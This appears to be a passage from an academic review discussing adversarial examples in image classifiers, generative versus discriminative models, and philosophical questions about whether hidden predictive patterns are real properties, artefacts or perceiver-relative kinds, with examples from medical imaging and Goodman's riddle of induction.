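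Reznik and colleagues might have got different results with a different perturbation budget. All the networks they tested had trained against $\ell_\infty$ perturbations of 4/255, and the type of budget made a clear difference in Golan and colleagues' experiment on handwritten digits. There, a network trained against $\ell_2$ perturbations correlated at 0.565 with people's ratings of controversial digits, while one trained against $\ell_\infty$ perturbations correlated at 0.459, no better than several standard networks. On CIFAR-10, the two kinds of robust network were almost equal. The ImageNet result may therefore not hold for every form of adversarial training. Reznik and colleagues also had only one trained copy of each network, so they couldn't separate the effects of its design from those of its random start.

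### Classifiers that learn what images look like

Reznik and colleagues suggest that generative classifiers might have more human-like boundaries. An ordinary, or discriminative, classifier learns only the probability of a label given an image, $p(y|x)$. A generative classifier learns how probable an image is given each category, $p(x|y)$, and chooses the category that makes the image most probable. A discriminative network can tell cats from horses by any pattern that separates them, whereas a generative one has to account for the whole image, including parts that don't help with the choice. Training therefore gives the generative network more information about images that resemble neither animal.

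In Golan and colleagues' digit experiment, a generative model with a separate network for each digit best predicted people's ratings of controversial images. Its correlation with those ratings was 0.671, compared with 0.565 for the better of the robust networks. On ordinary digits its correlation was 0.779, lower than that of every discriminative network, which scored about 0.9.

This model did not scale up to photographs, so for CIFAR-10 they used a joint energy model, which combines both kinds of training. It uses the same scores $z_y$ that a softmax turns into label probabilities. Adding the same amount to every score leaves those probabilities unchanged, so ordinary training leaves the overall level of the scores free. A joint energy model uses this freedom to represent how probable the image itself is:

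$$\log p(x) = \log \sum_y e^{z_y(x)} - \log Z$$

where $Z$ is a constant that makes the probabilities of all possible images add up to one. Static should then get low scores for every category, instead of a high score for whichever category it happens to resemble most.

The Wide ResNet in the earlier table has the same design as the joint energy model but was trained in the ordinary way. On controversial images, its correlation with people's ratings was 0.162, compared with 0.351 for the joint energy model. The two robust networks did nearly as well as the joint energy model on these images, and the difference was not significant. The joint energy model was clearly better on ordinary photographs, where it scored 0.827 and they scored below 0.7. It seems to offer much of the benefit of adversarial training with less of its downside, though people still predict one another's ratings much better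 than it does. In the interview *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models*, from Columbia's Zuckerman Institute, Kriegeskorte takes these results as evidence that human vision combines quick discriminative guesses with generative computation.

Larger generative models at first seemed to support this view. In *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023) turned text-to-image models into classifiers. They added noise to a test picture, had a diffusion model remove it using the prompt "A bad photo of a dog", and repeated this for each category. They then chose the category whose reconstruction was closest to the original. When a picture combined one object's outline with another's texture, Google's Imagen followed the outline in 99% of the cases where it chose either, compared with 96% for people. It also made mistakes on the same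 distorted pictures as people more often than any earlier network, with a chance-corrected agreement (Cohen's kappa) of 0.31.

But Imagen, as they used it, shrinks every picture to 64 by 64 pixels, which removes fine detail. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, tested whether this explains its advantage. They blurred the input to a CLIP network, which doesn't generate pictures, without retraining it. The network's kappa rose from 0.28 to 0.37, higher than Imagen's. Shrinking the pictures to Imagen's resolution and enlarging them again raised it to 0.35. Wolff and colleagues point out that human vision also filters out fine detail, especially when pictures are shown for only a fifth of a second, as in these tests. Much of Imagen's resemblance to people therefore seems to come from its input, and generative training may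 have contributed little.

This explanation applies less easily to the joint energy model, which takes in the same small pictures as its discriminative counterpart. However, Golan and colleagues' version adjusted each picture slightly to make it more probable before classifying it, which may have removed some fine detail.

In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) trained joint energy models with the same design and data but different objectives, giving a weight of $\alpha$ to the generative part and $1-\alpha$ to the discriminative part. They compared the models with people on six tests, including similarity judgements, the perceived glossiness of surfaces and the parts of a picture that people find informative. A mix of the two objectives did best on every test, with the best $\alpha$ ranging from about 0.3 for the informative parts to 0.8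 for matching people's uncertainty about ambiguous pictures.

The poor results at $\alpha = 1$ are expected on tests that require labels, because a purely generative model of this kind never learns to assign them. The comparison with $\alpha = 0$ is more informative. Some generative training helped on every test, but the gains were uneven. On one measure of whether people can notice a distortion, the best mixed model scored 57.5%, slightly below the 58.4% of an older discriminative network.

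None of the six tests used controversial stimuli, so it is unknown whether generative training moves category boundaries closer to people's for pictures as varied as ImageNet's. Reznik and colleagues have released their pictures and people's answers, so anyone could run a generative classifier on them. A high score would be encouraging but not conclusive, because the four original networks also agreed with people much more often on pictures that targeted other networks than on pictures that targeted them. A harder test would be to find new pictures that the generative classifier and a robust network classify differently, and ask people to judge those.

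## Whether hidden predictive patterns are real properties, artefacts or another perceiver's kinds

Comparisons between networks and people usually treat people's answers as the standard. That is reasonable for categories like cats and lions, since people chose them and supplied the labels. But it doesn't settle whether the patterns that only networks use are worse guides to the world than the ones people use, and the philosopher Buckner (2020) argues in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* that we can't assume they are.

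### Predictive but not natural to us

Buckner's argument has five steps.

1. Some of the patterns behind adversarial examples predict the labels of new photographs. Buckner takes this from the relabelling experiments of Ilyas and colleagues.
2. People do not perceive these patterns, so the patterns fall outside the inborn sense of similarity that Quine described. In Quine's sense they are not natural.
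3. Quine's defence of that inborn sense was practical. Natural selection gives us some reason to trust the properties that strike us as alike, but it gives us no reason to think that all others would fail.
4. Quine expected mature sciences to discard inborn similarity bit by bit, and to keep whichever properties appear in their most successful theories.
5. So a property that no person finds natural could still be projectible, and a science might do better by using it.

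The conclusion is only that this could happen. Buckner offers protein folding as an example of where it might. In its first competition, DeepMind's AlphaFold beat the best analytical models on 40 of 43 test proteins. Later research suggested that networks detect "interaction fingerprints" spread across a whole molecule, and Buckner speculates that these fingerprints resemble the patterns behind adversarial examples.

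The second step is the weakest. In the version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Buckner derives it from the definition of an adversarial attack, which changes how a network classifies an image but not how a person does. But a person's classification can stay the same even if the pattern has a small effect, and people who compare two versions of a picture do respond slightly to some perturbations. Quine's spacing of qualities comes in degrees, so it would be safer to say that people give these patterns very little weight. The argument still works with this change, because evolution doesn't guarantee that our weights are the best ones for prediction.

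Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors*, suggests that people may fail to use these patterns only because their perception is less acute, so networks' verdicts on adversarial examples may not be mistakes. This seems wrong for the panda that a network classifies as a gibbon. The photograph is of a panda, so "gibbon" is the wrong label even if the altered image contains a pattern that usually goes with gibbons. Similarly, a person who sees smoke from a smoke machine and infers a fire has drawn a false conclusion from a usually reliable sign.

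Buckner acknowledges that if nobody can grasp such a pattern, an explanation that relies on it will probably not give anyone the feeling of understanding that many philosophers expect from a good explanation.

### Lens flares, overshoots and birds

Much of the debate about adversarial examples assumes that a pattern is either random noise or a real regularity. Buckner adds a third possibility, the artefact, a systematic and repeatable pattern that arises when an instrument interacts with the world. A lens flare, for example, carries information about the position and brightness of light sources, but its shape and colour depend as much on the lens as on the lights. It doesn't mislead us, because we know what causes it.

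Buckner's second example, the Gibbs phenomenon, comes from signal processing. Take a signal that jumps back and forth between −1 and 1. A Fourier series approximates it by adding up smooth waves:

$$S_N(x) = \frac{4}{\pi} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{\sin\big((2k-1)x\big)}{2k-1}$$

The signal never rises above 1, but the sum of the waves does, just after each upward jump. Adding more waves moves this peak closer to the jump without lowering it. The sum peaks at about 1.18 with either five waves or 125, but the peak comes a twentieth of a cycle after the jump with five and a five-hundredth of a cycle after it with 125. Somebody who saw only the sum could use the peak to locate the jump, but would overestimate the signal's height by 18%. Buckner points out that the overshoot might help a doctor time the phases of a heartbeat but mislead one who needs the voltage to adjust a pacemaker.

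A pattern isn't necessarily an artefact just because an observer can't see it. Many birds have four kinds of colour-detecting cell, while most people have three, so plumage that looks dull to us can have stark contrasts for another bird. Buckner counts these extra colours as real patterns in the plumage. A biologist who ignored them would struggle to explain why a mating display works.

The term "artefact" is also hard to define exactly. If it means an unwanted pattern that the instrument introduces, the same pattern can be an artefact for one purpose and not for another. The director J. J. Abrams filled a *Star Trek* film with lens flares on purpose, and Buckner doesn't count those as artefacts.

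When an animal is photographed and the picture is classified, either the camera or the network could produce artefacts. Buckner writes mostly about the network. The relabelling experiments limit what can be true of the network, although Ilyas and colleagues did not draw this inference themselves. A new network trained on attacked pictures did well on unaltered photographs, so some pattern in the pixel values of those photographs must correlate with the labels. That pattern could still come from the camera, since lens flare is in the pixel values too. It could even resemble the Gibbs overshoot, which appears when a Fourier series approximates a jump in a signal. The overshoot predicts the jump because the jump is real, and two networks that process images in similar ways might compute the same overshoot from it.

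### Causes, agreement and intervention

Buckner proposes three ways to find out whether a hidden pattern is an artefact. The first is to classify such patterns and discover what produces each kind. Researchers did this with the faint checkerboards that covered pictures made by early image-generating networks. They traced the checkerboards to the size of the steps in which the network laid down its output, and could then predict and reduce them.

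For a first classification, Buckner uses the two constructions that Goh described, and would discard mixtures such as furriness plus a meaningless statistic but might keep sums of many weak features. (Buckner describes these sums as robust, although Goh offered them as examples of fragile features.)

A blog post, HLRS's *The strangest error*, objects that no general theory of artefacts is possible. Such a theory would have to predict a network's artefacts without running the network, which the post argues would require a justified general rule for telling good inductions from bad ones. If Goodman's riddle has no solution, there is no such rule. This may be right about a complete theory, but Buckner's programme can make progress with less. Researchers explained the checkerboards without solving the riddle, because they only needed to know how one operation works.

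The second test comes from sociology. No single method there is fully reliable, so researchers study the same question in several ways and trust an answer more if several methods give it. Buckner suggests training many kinds of network on the same data to see whether the same pattern appears. But researchers won't know which design choices to vary until they know which choices produce which patterns.

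The third test is to change the pattern and see whether the thing it predicts changes too. Buckner regularly cycled through a forest where flickering sunlight gave him a migraine aura, a shimmering shape in his vision. The aura was a perfect sign of being in that forest on a sunny day, but medicine that removed it would have left the forest unchanged, so the aura was not a feature of the forest. But if a scientist could change a protein's fold by changing its interaction fingerprint, the fingerprint would almost certainly be real.

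Buckner worried that this test might be too strict for some sciences. The test appears only in the preprint. The published article replaces it with a broader list of scientific virtues, such as precision and fit with established theory, that a pattern might have even if nobody can understand it.

The intervention test, if applied carelessly, would rule out every feature of every photograph. An attacker who changes the hidden pattern in a picture of a panda changes the network's label but not the panda, and painting over the black patches in the picture wouldn't change the panda either. A fairer test would change the animal or the camera and check whether the pattern changes too. Researchers could photograph one dog with two cameras, or before and after clipping its coat. The pattern would be a trace of the camera if it changed with the camera, or a sign of something about the dog if it changed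 with the coat. The experiments on adversarial examples discussed so far can't be used to decide between these because they all altered pictures.

### Hidden patterns in medical images

Medicine is a good place to try these tests because the aim is to find out whether the patient has the disease. A radiologist's reading of a scan is one way to do that, and a pattern that no radiologist can see might be another.

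*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* repeats the relabelling experiment on five image sets from the public MedMNIST collection: tissue slides, chest X-rays, retinal scans, CT slices of organs and breast ultrasound. The researchers shrank the images to 32 by 32 pixels and trained a standard network on each set. They then perturbed the training images towards random labels, changing each pixel value by at most 4/255, and trained a new network on the results.

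The new networks scored well above chance on unaltered images from all five sets. On the tissue slides they reached 59.24%, where guessing would give 11%. On the X-rays, which show either pneumonia or healthy lungs, they reached 81.62%, where guessing would give 50% and an adversarially trained network scored 83.68%. (These figures average the accuracy for each category, so that common categories don't dominate.)

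The researchers also tested networks on images they had corrupted with blur, noise, contrast changes or heavy compression. The table gives results for two of the sets.

| Images | Training | Unaltered | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides | Standard | 88.55% | 24.89% |
| Tissue slides | Adversarial | 76.08% | 45.78% |
| Retinal scans | Standard | 82.90% | 27.72% |
| Retinal scans | Adversarial | 72.60% | 60.90% |

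Standard networks were better on clean images and much worse on corrupted ones. On the retinal scans, which fall into four categories, they did little better than guessing. Networks trained only on the hidden patterns also fell to just above chance, except on the X-rays, where they still did well.

Robust features leaking into the relabelled images could explain why that supposedly fragile pattern withstood blur and noise. This can happen when target labels are random, as they were here, and the researchers did not run the deterministic version that guards against it. Alternatively, the pattern may simply have been less fragile than the others.

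The study can't distinguish signs of disease from traces of the imaging process, and the researchers did not set out to do so. None of Buckner's tests has been applied to these patterns. The study doesn't identify what causes them, it uses a single network design, and all its interventions are on images rather than on patients or scanners. The corruption results fit both explanations, because blur would remove the faint traces of a particular scanner as well as a fine change in tissue that accompanies a disease.

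Hidden predictive patterns may well be traces of the imaging process. heise's *Smart Hans effect* describes a network that classified lung X-rays as showing Covid-19 or not partly from notes at the edge of the image. The effect is named after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from its owner. The Berlin institute BIFOLD reports that common benchmarks do not reveal when a network succeeds this way. If sick patients in both the training and the test images come mostly from one hospital, a network can score well by recognising the hospital rather than the disease.

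Particle physicists have a technique that could help. Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, describes how they tested what a network used to recognise collisions that had produced a new particle. They weighted their simulated data so that the mass reconstructed from each collision no longer distinguished these collisions from others. In one model the network's performance fell to chance, so it had been relying on the mass.

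Something similar should work for scans, though this is an extrapolation from the physics. Suppose one hospital supplies 800 scans of sick patients and 200 of healthy ones, and another supplies the reverse. A network could then be right 80% of the time just by recognising the hospital. If each scan from the larger group at each hospital is given a quarter of the weight, sick and healthy patients count equally at both, and recognising the hospital no longer helps. If a hidden pattern still predicted disease, that would be evidence that it was more than a sign of which hospital the scan came from. The method works only for confounders that somebody has thought of and recorded.

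Predictive success may not be enough to justify relying on a pattern. Rathkopf and Heinrichs (2023), in *Learning to Live with Strange Error*, imagine an oncologist who is right about 950 patients in 1,000 and a medical AI that is right about 990. They argue that when the two disagree, the AI's verdict is not necessarily better justified, because its few errors may be unlike any that a person would make. They borrow an example from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, in which a man named Roger identifies pictures of cubes almost perfectly but occasionally calls one a hippopotamus. We would begin to doubt that Roger knows what a cube is. Rathkopf and Heinrichs also want a theory of artefacts, so that doctors could anticipate such errors.

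### How far the comparison with grue goes

A hidden pattern that works on ordinary images and fails on altered ones looks a little like grue. The closest parallel is an artificial feature Nakkiran defined, which matches a robust feature on every natural photograph and reverses it on every other image. No collection of natural photographs, however large, can favour one feature over the other, just as no emerald examined before the critical date can favour green over grue.

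Goodman's reply to the objection that grue is contrived because its definition mentions a date also applies to the twin, whose definition mentions natural photographs. Someone who started with grue and its mirror image, "bleen", could define green as "grue before the date and bleen afterwards". We can likewise define the robust feature as "the twin on natural photographs and its reverse elsewhere", so neither the robust feature's definition nor the twin's is simpler in itself.

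Adversarial training breaks the tie by showing the network altered images, for which the two features predict different labels, and supplying the labels. This is like giving a learner emeralds from after the date, already marked "green". The researchers stipulated those labels rather than observing them, by deciding that a panda is still a panda after a small change to the image. The decision is surely right about the animal, but it means that a robust network learned from its trainers, rather than discovered, that the robust feature is more natural than its twin. This is an inference from how the training works, and neither Nakkiran nor Buckner draws it.

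Buckner instead compares grue with Goh's mixtures because both seem gerrymandered, but that comparison is weaker. Suppose furriness has a correlation of 0.8 with the label, and we add to it an unrelated statistic with the same variance. The mixture's correlation with the label is 0.8/√2, or about 0.57, so furriness alone predicts the label better. Grue, however, fits the evidence gathered before its date exactly as well as green does, which is why it is a puzzle.

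A more important difference is that the patterns networks actually learn, unlike grue, keep predicting the labels of new photographs. They have begun to build up the record of successful projection that Goodman thought separated green from grue.

The predictive record of hidden patterns holds only under certain conditions. The corrupted medical images are probably the nearest thing in these experiments to an emerald examined after the date in the definition of "grue". The network's rule had worked on most ordinary retinal scans, but it failed when the images became blurred or noisy. Green is also reliable only under certain conditions, since people cannot sort emeralds by colour under a sodium street lamp. The difference is one of degree, in how often conditions fall outside the range in which a property works, and a new scanner might be enough to make a hidden pattern fail.

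### The case that naturalness depends on the perceiver

According to Hatef, a property may be entrenched in a language (Goodman's view), in a creature's cognition (Quine's view), or in the structure of the world. Most of the evidence about networks can be read as support for entrenchment in cognition.

On this reading, training shaped networks much as natural selection shaped our ancestors. Patterns kept their weight only if they helped predict labels. If surviving such a process entitles us to rely on green, then a network is entitled to rely on its patterns too, at least in the surroundings that shaped it. Our ancestors had to recognise a leopard at dusk, in rain and half hidden by leaves, but an image classifier only had to label one fixed collection of photographs, so it came to rely on fine detail that rain would destroy.

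Other findings fit this reading. Networks trained for different tasks on the same photographs pick up different patterns, and whether a pattern counts as fragile depends on the limit people set on how much an image can be changed.

A purely cognitive standard is too easy to meet. *Conceptual Spaces* (Scholz, 2024) examines one of the most precise, proposed by the cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors. He represents a creature's qualities as a space in which nearby points are similar, and calls a property natural only if it fills a convex region, meaning that anything between two members is also a member. Green meets this standard, but grue does not, because its region in a space of colours and times breaks apart at the date.

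Now apply this to a network. Its last layer gives an image with internal features $g$ the label $k$ whenever

$$(w_k - w_j)\cdot g + b_k - b_j \ge 0 \quad \text{for every other label } j$$

where $w$ and $b$ are the layer's weights and offsets. Each condition cuts the feature space along a flat boundary and keeps one side, and what remains after any number of such cuts is convex. So every category of every ordinary classifier is convex in the network's own space. That includes the category "8" in the network that Wallace trained to call a dress an 8. The calculation isn't in Scholz's paper, but it illustrates a worry that Gärdenfors raised himself, that anyone can make a favourite property natural by choosing a suitable space.

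Scholz objects that a cognitive standard can't explain why some concepts work. If we trust convex concepts because they have helped us predict, calling them natural adds nothing to the fact that they have helped.

### The case that it does not

Scholz therefore argues that naturalness depends partly on the world, using the miracles argument. Predictions based on our concepts succeed so often that it would be a miracle if those concepts didn't match some structure that exists independently of us. The argument also applies to hidden patterns, although Scholz doesn't discuss them. The success of networks trained on the relabelled pictures would be an absurd coincidence if ordinary photographs didn't contain such patterns.

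Hatef points out that scientists' interests helped create the concept of a quark, but quarks would exist without scientists, whereas money would stop being money if people stopped treating it as money. Hidden patterns seem to be like quarks in that their correlation with the label was already in the photographs, although a network's training explains why it learned them. But whether a pattern counts as non-robust depends entirely on the perturbation budget people set, and in that respect hidden patterns seem more like money.

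This is a modest kind of realism, and it falls well short of treating these patterns as natural properties in Lewis's sense. A falling barometer predicts a storm, and the correlation is real, but the reading doesn't cause storms or make them resemble one another. Lewis's natural properties account for both causation and resemblance, while the relabelling experiments test only prediction.

A realist can look for further evidence in how many different predictions a property supports. On an influential account by the philosopher Richard Boyd, which Scholz mentions, a natural kind is a cluster of properties that some mechanism holds together. Common descent holds the properties of pandas together, so someone who learns that an animal is a panda can predict its diet, bones and DNA. The hidden pattern in a photograph of a panda predicts the label "panda", but as far as anyone has shown, it predicts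 the animal's diet only through that label.

Li and colleagues found that non-robust features did well under the kind of training that had produced them and much worse under other kinds, while robust features did well under all of them. If working across many kinds of training is a mark of a natural property, robust features are more natural than non-robust ones. This is an interpretation of their result, and it is uncertain because the other training methods may have done nothing to make a network learn faint patterns.

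The best-supported position is that the correlations exist whether or not anybody detects them, but which of them a system treats as signs of similarity depends on the system. The experiments don't show that networks have found a truer set than ours. The extra colours that birds see are better candidates for natural properties than any hidden pattern in CIFAR-10, because plumage contrasts affect which birds mate. Nobody has yet found a hidden pattern that affects anything except networks and, very slightly, people.

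### What agreement among networks proves

Many networks finding the same pattern is stronger evidence that the pattern belongs to the structure of the world if the networks could have gone wrong independently. Suppose each of five networks has a 30% chance of producing a particular false pattern. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five produce it is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. If the false pattern comes from something they share, all five will produce it 30% of the time, and a thousand more networks of the same sort would provide no further evidence.

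The Gibbs phenomenon is an extreme case. Everyone who approximates the same jump with the same Fourier series finds exactly the same overshoot, even though the signal never rises above 1. One person who used a running average instead would find no overshoot, and that result would be better evidence about the signal than everyone else's agreement.

Most networks in this research learned from the same few collections of photographs, with labels from the same people, by adjusting their weights in much the same way. When networks with different random starting weights agree on a pattern, it is not an accident of those weights, and when networks trained on separate halves of a collection agree, it is not an accident of individual pictures. The pattern could still be an artefact of the cameras, the way people collected the pictures or the training method. Robust networks also share a similar perturbation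 budget, and they agree with one another far better than with monkeys.

The most informative comparisons are between systems that have less in common. Adversarial examples transfer poorly between networks trained for different tasks. Two robust networks agreed no more often than a network and a person did when judging unusual pictures designed to make other networks disagree. These results count against the idea that networks in general are converging on an objective set of kinds, though there may still be particular patterns that every method would find.

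Disagreement can also mislead. People and birds disagree about plumage, even though the colours are real. So Buckner's second test can raise or lower our confidence that a pattern is real, but it can't settle the question without the third.

### Whether a network means the same by "cat"

A child and a network could learn the word "cat" from the same thousand labelled pictures. As in Goodman's riddle, endlessly many rules fit those pictures, so the child and the network might not mean the same thing by the word.

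The deterministic relabelled set comes close to showing that different learners can draw different rules from the same examples. Nobody has tested people on it, but a person who learned English from it would almost certainly go by what the pictures visibly show and think "frog" meant dog, whereas the network leaned towards the rule based on hidden patterns.

Networks and people classify ordinary pictures the same way, so the difference between their rules goes unnoticed. The forum post *Ironing Out the Squiggles* raises the worry that a network that seems to have learned to recognise birds may have learned an alien set of images that includes many obvious non-birds and leaves out many obvious birds. If the meaning of a word is the full set of images a speaker would apply it to, then networks and people certainly mean different things by "bird". But by that standard, so do two different networks,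 and so do two people who disagree about a blurry photograph.

Boge thinks it is a mistake to credit networks with alien concepts, because they have no concepts, only functional concept proxies. These are internal states that function as concepts in some tasks but not in others. For GoogLeNet, "panda" would then be an arrangement of pixels that determines the label and happens to occur with pandas. He compares the network to a police officer who lets a wanted criminal through a checkpoint because the man is wearing a little make-up. We would wonder what was wrong with the officer rather than say the officer had an unusual concept of the man.

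The comparison is circular. The make-up is a small change both to the officer and to us, because we recognise faces in the same way. A perturbation that is small by our measure can be large by the network's, which gives more weight to changes in the features the network uses as evidence. Similarly, a new soap that no person would notice might confuse a dog that knows its owner by smell, though nothing would be wrong with the dog.

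Boge's other argument is better. He holds that to have a concept, a creature must be able to combine it with other concepts and use it for more than one purpose. The parrot Alex could say whether two objects matched in colour or in shape, even when the objects and colours were new to him. An image classifier can do nothing with "cat" except output it. It can't infer that the animal has a spine or compare the colours of two cats. This argument applies to the classifiers in the experiments, but much less to current systems that answer questions about pictures. Boge himself expected that it would be easier to argue that networks have concepts if they took several kinds of input.

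The riddle has less force on another view of meaning. Many philosophers hold that a word like "cat" refers directly to the kind of animal that the original examples belonged to, whatever signs a speaker uses to recognise it. A child who calls a fox a cat still means cat, and is wrong. Calling the gibbon label an error similarly assumes that the network's output "panda" is about pandas and not about a pattern of pixels. It seems to be about pandas only because the people who labelled the pictures and read the answers use the word that way. If a network had its own use for the pattern, as a bird has for the colours of another bird's feathers, we would have a reason to say that its output meant something else.
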